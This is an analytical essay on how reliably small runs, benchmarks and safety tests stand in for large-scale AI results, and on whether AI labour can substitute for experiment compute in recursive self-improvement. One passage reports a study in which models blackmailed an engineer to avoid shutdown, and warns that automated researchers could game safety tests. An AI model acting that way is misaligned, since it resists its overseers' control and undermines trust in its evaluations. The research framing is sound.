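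Developers train the largest models only once, so they cannot compare two versions at full size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments researchers substitute rest on assumptions that may turn out to be false. For example, researchers who want to know how much private data a model would leak often add the data to a finished model in a short extra round of training instead of training a new model from scratch. The data usually appears several times in the extra round but only once in ordinary training, so the substitute experiment exaggerates the leak.

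Smaller runs can save a great deal. The computing for a training run is roughly

c = 6pd

where p is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and d is the amount of training data. Developers usually increase both together, so a model with half the parameters costs a quarter as much to train. By this rule, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The saving is comparable to that in chipmaking, where the etching simulator at Lam Research cost about one nine-thousandth as much per recipe as a real trial.

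The small run is a real experiment on a small model, but it is only a stand-in for the large run. It therefore has much the same role as a process simulator, and someone has to check its results against those of the large run. Benchmark scores and safety tests are also stand-ins, and someone has to check them against what they are meant to represent.

| What researchers measure | What they want to know | What takes the place of the wafer | Main cost | When to repeat it |
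|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated manufacturing step | Result in the factory | Test wafers | Two to three months per batch | At every process node |
| Small training run | Result of a large run | A larger run | Computing, which rises with the square of model size | When the training method, data or target size changes |
| Benchmark score | Usefulness in practice | People using the model for real work | Skilled people's time | For new models, and once developers optimise for the benchmark |
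| Behaviour in a test | Behaviour elsewhere | Audits in unfamiliar situations, and monitoring of actual use | Inventing the situations and judging the behaviour | After each change in training |

### From small runs to large ones

Research on optimisers illustrates how a result can change with scale. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the usual one is AdamW. Several papers had reported that new optimisers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, each carefully tuned, on models of four sizes. For models with 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only 1.1 times as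 much.

Many of the earlier claims rested on a badly tuned version of AdamW. Changing a single setting in one popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining advantage in loss did not show up in benchmark scores, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98%. The researchers extended the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW even on loss.

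Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. When they used mathematical rules to adjust each optimiser's settings as the model grew, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong rules, so the decline that Wen, Hall and colleagues observed may come from the choice of settings rather than from the optimisers.

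Such disagreements are hard to resolve because a small error in the loss produces a large error in the estimate of computing needed. If loss falls with computing to the power of 0.05, a figure that Qiu and colleagues take from the lower end of published estimates, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in the computing needed. An optimiser's whole advantage could come from having slightly better-tuned settings than its rival. Neither group trained a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that size but not how much it improves on AdamW.

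Good tuning takes many runs. To extrapolate, researchers usually fit a formula called a scaling law, such as

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where L is the loss and E is the part of it that would remain however large the model and the data became. Lourie and colleagues fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see the law at all. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

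Even so, this kind of calibration takes little computing. By their rule for estimating it, 256 runs at each of the four small sizes would use about a third as much computing as one run of a billion-parameter model. Extrapolating far beyond the measurements is harder. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a manageable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle which was better. Over the sizes they tested, the arrangement that most developers now use performed better. When they extended the curves, the other design eventually overtook it if each design had its own value of E, but not if both had the same E. Small runs don't pin down E well enough to show which assumption is right.

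Choosing training data from small runs is also somewhat unreliable. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide* (2025), using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes and three random starting points. When they compared pairs of collections using models with 150 million parameters, the collection that did better was also the better one for models with a billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Mistakes are most likely where the difference between collections is small. The small runs used about 2% of the computing of the large ones, and none of eight methods based on scaling laws gave better decisions for the same computing.

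Some of the largest improvements in AI may be hard to measure in small runs. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. They concluded that most of the improvement came from changes whose benefit grows with scale.

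The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this gap to the large models of 2023 and found a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these two changes account for a gain of about 1,300 times, out of the 3,360 times that the group could reconstruct, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen that it was better but greatly underestimated by how much.

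Their own experiments stopped at about 29 million parameters, so this conclusion also depends on a very long extrapolation. If the conclusion is right, there is also a limit to what automated researchers could achieve with the computing they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a large improvement in algorithms would not produce an equally large improvement in AI capabilities until the laboratory had enough training compute to take advantage of it.

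Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones has also worked well. König and colleagues cite a model with 67 billion parameters whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computing. But they stress that small runs alone cannot show whether a prediction will hold at a larger size, and that scaling laws often fail when the mix of training data changes. An AI laboratory may therefore have to test its predictions against larger runs again whenever it changes its data, and these tests become more expensive as its models grow.

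### From benchmark scores to practical use

Even a full-size training run only shows how well the model does on what researchers measure. They usually start with the loss, because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. If researchers change the data, a lower loss may no longer mean a more capable model, so they have to use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers.

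Small runs predict results on some benchmarks better than on others. Magnusson and colleagues found that even very small models could predict which data would give the best results on a set of easy science questions. For a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models whose results they were trying to predict. They could improve many predictions by recording how much probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting correct answers, though this doesn't make a benchmark a better measure of usefulness.

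König and colleagues call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. They cite evidence that developers increasingly choose training data that resemble benchmark tasks. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the programming problems in a benchmark and the old one solved 70%. The new model may be better at programming, or it may have been trained on more problems of that kind. A laboratory could find out by giving both models to programmers for their ordinary work and comparing what the programmers finish with each.

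Like a wafer experiment, such a trial has few parts that faster computers can speed up, so Amdahl's law limits how much time faster training can save. An AI laboratory can shorten the trial when the model is meant for its own research, because its staff and agents can start using the model at once. A trial of a model for hospitals or schools needs users who do not work for the laboratory.

A benchmark's calibration can also become outdated because developers change their models to suit the benchmark, whereas silicon doesn't change to suit a process simulator. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes this feedback as a reason why AI improves so fast and why understanding lags behind. The more an automated researcher raises a score, the more a laboratory needs fresh evidence that the score still measures what it used to.

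### From tests to behaviour elsewhere

Safety research has a similar problem, because a model can learn to behave well in a test without behaving well in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a fault that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had found a year earlier. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

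Another kind of training, which taught the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, looked much less like the test. Three million tokens of this material reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 84 million tokens of test-like cases. Because the two methods scored equally well, only evidence from outside the test can show which one changed the model's behaviour more widely.

An automated researcher that keeps whichever change gives the best test score could easily make this mistake. It could run thousands of trials, measure each one correctly, and still choose a method that works only on the test. More computing would not correct the error, and might make it worse by letting it search more thoroughly for changes that suit the test.

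Training on good examples may not settle which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents discussing the principles the models should follow, then gave them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given the same training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described. So the examples were compatible with more than one set of values, just as a simulator's calibration data can fit more than one explanation.

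To tell such models apart, researchers need situations that the training did not cover. Running a model in a new situation takes few resources, but somebody has to invent the situation and judge whether the model's behaviour was acceptable. Other AI systems can do part of this work, though researchers then need to check those systems' judgement. An audit also loses much of its value once developers use it to choose or train models, so researchers need new ones. A wafer, by contrast, remains a fair test of an etching recipe however many similar wafers engineers have already used.

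### Predicting results without running experiments

If a computer could predict the outcome of a training run, AI research would have something closer to process simulation. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models which of two ideas from published papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without that training, it did little better than guessing.

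On 45 harder pairs, the system was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. On unpublished ideas, whose results no model could have read, the system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training matched or beat much larger ones, but it offers little evidence that their rankings help researchers.

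A weak predictor can still save time if it is much faster than the experiment. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare complete programs for machine-learning tasks, some of which can take nine hours to run. The better model was right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons. It picked the best program from a longer list only 31% of the time. Yet an agent that used such predictions to discard programs before running the rest reached its final level of performance six times as fast as one without them, and its results were 6% better.

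Newer models predict more accurately. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's predicted change in score with the actual change for 269 of the ideas in their experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of ideas, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, the idea with the highest predicted gain would on average have 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the best idea's advantage over an average idea. If the best idea would improve a score by 10 points more than an average one, the chosen idea would improve it by about 7 points more.

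Performance varied greatly between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in a task of recognising abusive comments, but only 39% in one of identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated large changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because a forecaster who is unsure which ideas will be exceptional should not predict exceptional results for any of them. Judging by the study's figures, the actual change averaged about 0.8 for each unit of change the model predicted, so its predictions were slightly too extreme on average, even though it underestimated the largest changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace them.

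*MLE-World* (2026), by Ko, Wang and colleagues, is the closest parallel to a calibrated process simulator. They trained a small language model on the records of 497,056 programs that AI agents had written and run for 17 machine-learning tasks. The model predicts what a new program would print, including error messages and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on the same tasks. The figure fell to 53.3% on three tasks left out of training, but much larger models without this training did worse.

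An agent then used these predictions to choose among four programs at each step. In a further version, it skipped the real run if the predictor was confident enough. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40%, and the final programs were about as good. Engineers reported a similar reduction in test wafers from process simulation, but this result is better evidence because Ko and colleagues measured it by running the agent with and without skipping. However, the predictor already had thousands of examples from each task, like a simulator used well within its calibrated range.

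The agent always ran a program if the predictor expected it to beat the best so far, much as a chipmaker still measures its chosen material on a wafer. The predictor also had trouble with programs that would exceed the time limit, because it had to estimate their running time from the code. These mistakes wasted the most computing, since a program that runs out of time uses its full allotment and produces nothing.

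Like process simulators, such predictors may need regular recalibration. As an agent learns from predictions, it starts to propose different experiments, and the old records may not predict their results well. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the predictor therefore receives the real results of a few of the most promising new proposals during training. The paper also describes another system that readjusts its predictions to real results at every training step. Recalibrating this often is practical only because each experiment is fairly short.

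### Where the gap is smallest

Formal mathematics comes closest to having no reality gap, provided the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The nearest equivalent in AI research is making software faster without changing what it computes. If an agent rewrites the code that multiplies matrices during training, a laboratory can run the new code on the chips it will use, compare its output with the old code's, and time both. The laboratory doesn't need to extrapolate to a larger model or ask users for their opinion. Tests can miss rare errors, but for some programs a formal proof could rule them out.

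Small models are nearly as favourable a case when a company will use them at the size it trained them. A program that predicts taxi fares, one of the tasks in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, needs no larger run to confirm its accuracy, because the developer can hold back some data and measure the errors on it. A gap opens only if future journeys differ from past ones.

New optimisers and model designs are harder to test, because a laboratory may want them for models thousands of times larger than those in its experiments. Well-tuned small runs can eliminate most bad ideas, but the remaining candidates need larger runs. Choosing training data is harder still, since changing the data also changes how a given loss relates to a model's abilities. The gap is widest for general usefulness and good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where even a full-size run leaves most of the question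 unanswered. An automated laboratory could reasonably adopt faster code the day after its agents wrote it, but it should not adopt a new method of safety training on the basis of the same agents' test scores.

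## Can more AI labour make up for a fixed amount of experiment compute?

A laboratory that automates its research could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but they would all have to share the laboratory's computing for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names this shared limit as one of two major obstacles to AI software improving itself ever faster without new hardware. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models.

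How much the shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate it. Whitfill and Wu got either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they counted compute. Runaway progress would be possible at the higher figure but almost impossible at the lower one.

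### What the elasticity means for research

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists often treat it as constant, which gives the formula

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the total research input, K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

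Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, and a laboratory multiplies its labour by 1,000 without adding any compute. This is close to a scenario in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. The table shows the factor by which the research input would increase.

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
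|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiment compute is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research output, however much labour is added. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour delivers most of the possible gain.

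The table overstates the gains because it leaves out the compute needed to run the extra labour. AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If the laboratory gave up half of its experiment compute to run a workforce a thousand times larger, research input would rise 261-fold at an elasticity of 2 and 22-fold at 1. At 0.5 it would not rise, because the loss of experiments would cancel out the gain in labour.

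### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line relating compute per worker to relative prices. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

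For example, suppose wages stay the same and the price of compute halves. With an elasticity of 1, a company would double its compute per worker and spend the same amount on it as before. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would buy six times as much compute per worker and spend three times as much on it. With an elasticity of zero, it would buy the same amount of compute per worker and spend half as much on it.

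Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period and the companies greatly increased their compute per worker. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after they allowed for uncertainty in the data.

However, a given amount of compute may be worth less to researchers as models grow. An experiment that used a tenth of the compute of a leading model in 2018 would use a tiny fraction of a leading model's compute in 2024. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

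E = xK/T

where T is the compute for training the company's main models. They then estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes half as expensive but the largest training run needs eight times as much of it, an experiment of that size costs four times as much. In both versions, compute took a growing share of the companies' spending. With a falling price, that suggests the companies were switching to compute, whereas with a rising price it suggests they couldn't do without it.

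The factor x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size as from a full-size one, x is 1,000. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute could then run 333 useful experiments instead of a third of one. As long as x stays the same, it has no effect on the estimated elasticity. But if automated researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth of the size, the company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Labour would then make up for compute even if researchers and experiments were strict complements. Small runs already predict some results well, but they are less reliable for methods whose benefits change with scale.

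### The conditions for runaway progress

To see what the elasticity implies, Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect the rate of new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms also let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with A while experiment compute stays fixed.

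If σ is above 1, progress runs away when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, so φ alone must exceed 1. Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8, and labour and compute have equal weights (γ = 0.5). The values to compare with 1 are then 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, so progress runs away only in the first case, where labour and compute are substitutes.

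Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers. But an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a large temporary acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.83, research input could still rise as much as 32-fold before fixed compute stopped it.

### How far to trust the two estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar.

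| Version | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row is an important exception because its estimate, 0.89, is below 1. Adjusting the price makes sense because a dollar of compute buys more research as algorithms improve. The effective price of compute has therefore fallen more than its rental price. The same rise in compute per worker is then a response to a larger fall in price, which lowers the estimate. With a standard error of about 0.1, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish weak complements from weak substitutes.

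The raw data are also rough. The staff counts include people in product and operations jobs, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in a given year. They also assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so they estimated how well human staff can replace compute. Applying their result to AI labour requires assuming that thousands of AI researchers would affect the need for experiments in the same way as a growing human staff did.

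Research compute is the roughest figure. Whitfill and Wu did not observe it, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose substitution they wanted to measure, never changes in their data. Once the regression controls for training compute, compute per worker can vary only through the number of workers. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but largely because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. They warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

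On the other hand, controlling for training compute cut the elasticity from 2.58 to nearly zero. That control should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure, so the raw-compute version is missing something, although near-frontier experiments may not be the right thing to add.

### What OpenAI spent on experiments

The one-third assumption comes from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, press reports put that spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models). But the research figure was amortised over "multiple years", so it may not be what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

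Much of the "training" compute also seems to have gone to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produce released models. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, published enough information when they went public for a similar estimate.

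| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents in the last column. The comparison exaggerates their error somewhat, because the other spending includes generating training data and training models that were never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys less computation. Still, OpenAI's ratio is unlikely to have been as low as one third.

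If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity would not change, because the regression's constant would absorb the error. But nobody knows how the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024. If companies devoted a larger share of their compute to experiments as compute became cheaper, the raw-compute regression would understate how readily they switched to experiment compute.

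Spending figures also affect the estimate of the weight γ. At an elasticity of 1, a company that balances its spending well spends a share γ on compute. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* reports that OpenAI projected 700 million dollars for salaries in 2024. Salaries make up 41% of the total if research compute is 1 billion dollars, but only 12% if it is Denain and Wu's 5 billion.

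The choice of weights makes a great difference. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input 32-fold if labour and compute have equal weights, tenfold if compute has a weight of two thirds, and only 2.3-fold if compute has a weight of 88%. The true effect of labour is probably larger than 2.3-fold, because salaries may leave out the company stock that staff receive, and a company that can't find enough good researchers will spend less on them than they are worth to it.

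Later figures do not settle the matter. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025 at roughly 19 billion dollars, but such totals normally combine staff and compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at 9.7 billion dollars, including 4.1 billion for training models and 2.7 billion for inference. Even if the remaining 2.9 billion had all gone to researchers, which it can't have, compute would have been 59% of research spending.

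### Are AI experiments like factory machines?

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Epoch AI had argued that labour and compute are probably complements, as labour and equipment are in much of the economy. It cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If labour and compute had equal weights, that elasticity would limit AI software progress to about six times its current rate.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing is a poor guide, partly because economists estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful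 input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

The manufacturing studies also compare more workers with fewer, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the company's best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it is reasonable to treat better researchers differently from more researchers, because a better researcher may choose a better experiment, while an extra one of the same ability may only want to run another.

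Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times the current speed is implausible, because there are so many ways to use abundant labour. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or make every piece of software more efficient. He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI software becomes 100,000 times as efficient at using training compute within a year, without new hardware.

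His estimate of the ceiling rests on judgement and conversations with researchers, and much of his conclusion depends on it. He also says the choice between 0.83 and 1 matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Yet by his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1, which is already a considerable difference.

Past spending is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute. Experiment compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so if the two were strong complements, additional compute should have become nearly useless, and companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on it. That share rose instead. This evidence is much weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way.

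Davidson replies that the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the past decade than at the start, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, which should have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers also rose over the decade and could have made up for part of the shortage.

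A thought experiment also suggests that faster researchers would help. If OpenAI's staff had the same computers but thought ten times more slowly, they would surely make much slower progress, and it would be an odd coincidence if the benefit of faster thinking stopped at exactly human speed. But the slower staff would have more computing than they could use, whereas researchers at real laboratories ask for more. Real laboratories may therefore already be close to the point where the computing available for experiments limits their progress.

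### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The constant-elasticity formula describes research at one moment. Over time, discoveries change how much a laboratory can do with its chips. An algorithm that trains a model of given ability with half the computing lets researchers run twice as many experiments on such models. If discoveries make experiments and AI researchers more efficient at the same rate, the equation for progress becomes

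dA/dt = θA^φ F(AK, AL)^λ = θA^(φ+λ) F(K, L)^λ

where K and L now stand for fixed amounts of hardware. The second step works because doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever the elasticity. Progress then runs away if φ + λ exceeds 1, even if labour and compute are strong complements. In the earlier example, with φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the sum of 1.2 would be enough at any elasticity.

This is probably the most serious challenge to the argument from fixed compute, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that experiments become more efficient as fast as AI labour does. Experiments consist mostly of training, while AI researchers run on inference, and the two may improve at different rates. If they do, and experiments and labour are complements, the slower one will eventually limit the rate of progress.

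The other assumption is that experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers always need experiments close in size to the latest model, better algorithms don't let them run more of them, because the laboratory also uses those algorithms to train a more capable model with the same chips. The laboratory could stop making its best model more capable for a while and concentrate on efficiency, which might produce an enormous number of AI researchers, all at the current level of ability.

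### Estimates from 2026

More recent models have not produced a better estimate of the elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes it from an existing model of AI automation. In the paper, this value describes how well different research tasks can replace one another. The paper counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and explicitly excludes experiment compute.

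Tadepalli's model has two conditions for runaway progress. AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and they must become efficient enough for fixed hardware to support a growing workforce. Each condition is met when its score is above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He cautions that this figure is not a probability. It also assumes no shortage of experiments, so it reflects only the other obstacles. The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that even a mild shortage could push it below the threshold.

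Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how large the effect could be. They estimated the return to research, meaning how many times the efficiency of software doubles when research input doubles once. On a logarithmic scale, they put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 1.3 a year and of its staff at 0.85. For software efficiency they used 1.1, based on estimates of how quickly language models in general have come to need less training compute. Giving compute two thirds of the weight,

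1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just short of the value of 1 needed for runaway progress, but it assumes that compute grows along with labour. If only labour grows and the elasticity is 1, the return falls to a third, about 0.32. The estimates based on numbers of published papers were higher, but the same correction put all of them below 1 too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It avoids the need for the elasticity by estimating how much more productive research becomes with each point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In its model, research productivity must rise by about 15% per point for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from using AI after its models had gained 16 points. Taken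 at face value, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Engineers probably overestimate their own speedup, so the true figure may be lower, but it also seems to be rising. This kind of direct measure would reflect any shortage of experiments so far, but it wouldn't show how much worse the shortage might become.

### Why current data cannot settle the question

Laboratories have not yet added enough AI labour for anyone to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents for each human workday. If an agent did as much in a day as a person, total labour would have roughly quadrupled. With labour and compute weighted equally and compute fixed, research input would then rise 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, twofold at 1 and 2.3-fold at 2. No one can measure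 research progress precisely enough to distinguish between these increases.

OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but the company notes that its compute had also grown significantly. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's total spending on compute is tripling each year, while its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At those rates agents would soon need all of the company's chips, so either growth in their use must slow or dividing chips between agents and experiments will become much harder.

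*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This survey would be cheap, but doubling one input is too small a change to reveal the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. With equal weights on the two, doubling only the researchers would raise research input by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish between these.

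Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. A large cut would reveal more than a small increase. If a team had a tenth of its usual compute, its research input would, according to the formula, fall to 18% of normal at an elasticity of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 43% at 2. The experiment would have to last long enough for the team to change its methods, or it would underestimate how well people can adapt. A second group with AI agents in place of some human staff would show whether agents affect the need for experiments in the same way as people.

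### What chipmaking adds

Chipmaking records can't provide an estimate of how well AI labour substitutes for experiment compute. They compare computing with wafers or with engineers, but in an AI laboratory computing supplies both the labour and the experiments. Estimates of the research effort behind Moore's law don't help either, because they add wages and equipment together.

But chipmaking does support Whitfill and Wu's suspicion that raw compute is the wrong unit. Chipmakers bought far more computing as it became cheaper, and much of the increase went on making each new node possible, though it could look like computing replacing wafers. The number of calculations used in mask correction grew enormously, far more than the number of masks corrected, so an economist's estimate of the increase would depend on which they counted. AI laboratories face a similar problem if each generation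 of models needs larger experiments.

Chipmaking also suggests that one elasticity may not describe all research. Simulated wafers replaced real ones fairly well under conditions close to those engineers had already measured, but poorly when a node introduced new materials. AI labour may likewise replace many experiments when it refines a familiar training method, because good predictions can eliminate most candidates. For an unfamiliar method whose benefit appears only at large scale, more AI labour might produce more proposals without reducing the number of large runs needed to choose between them.

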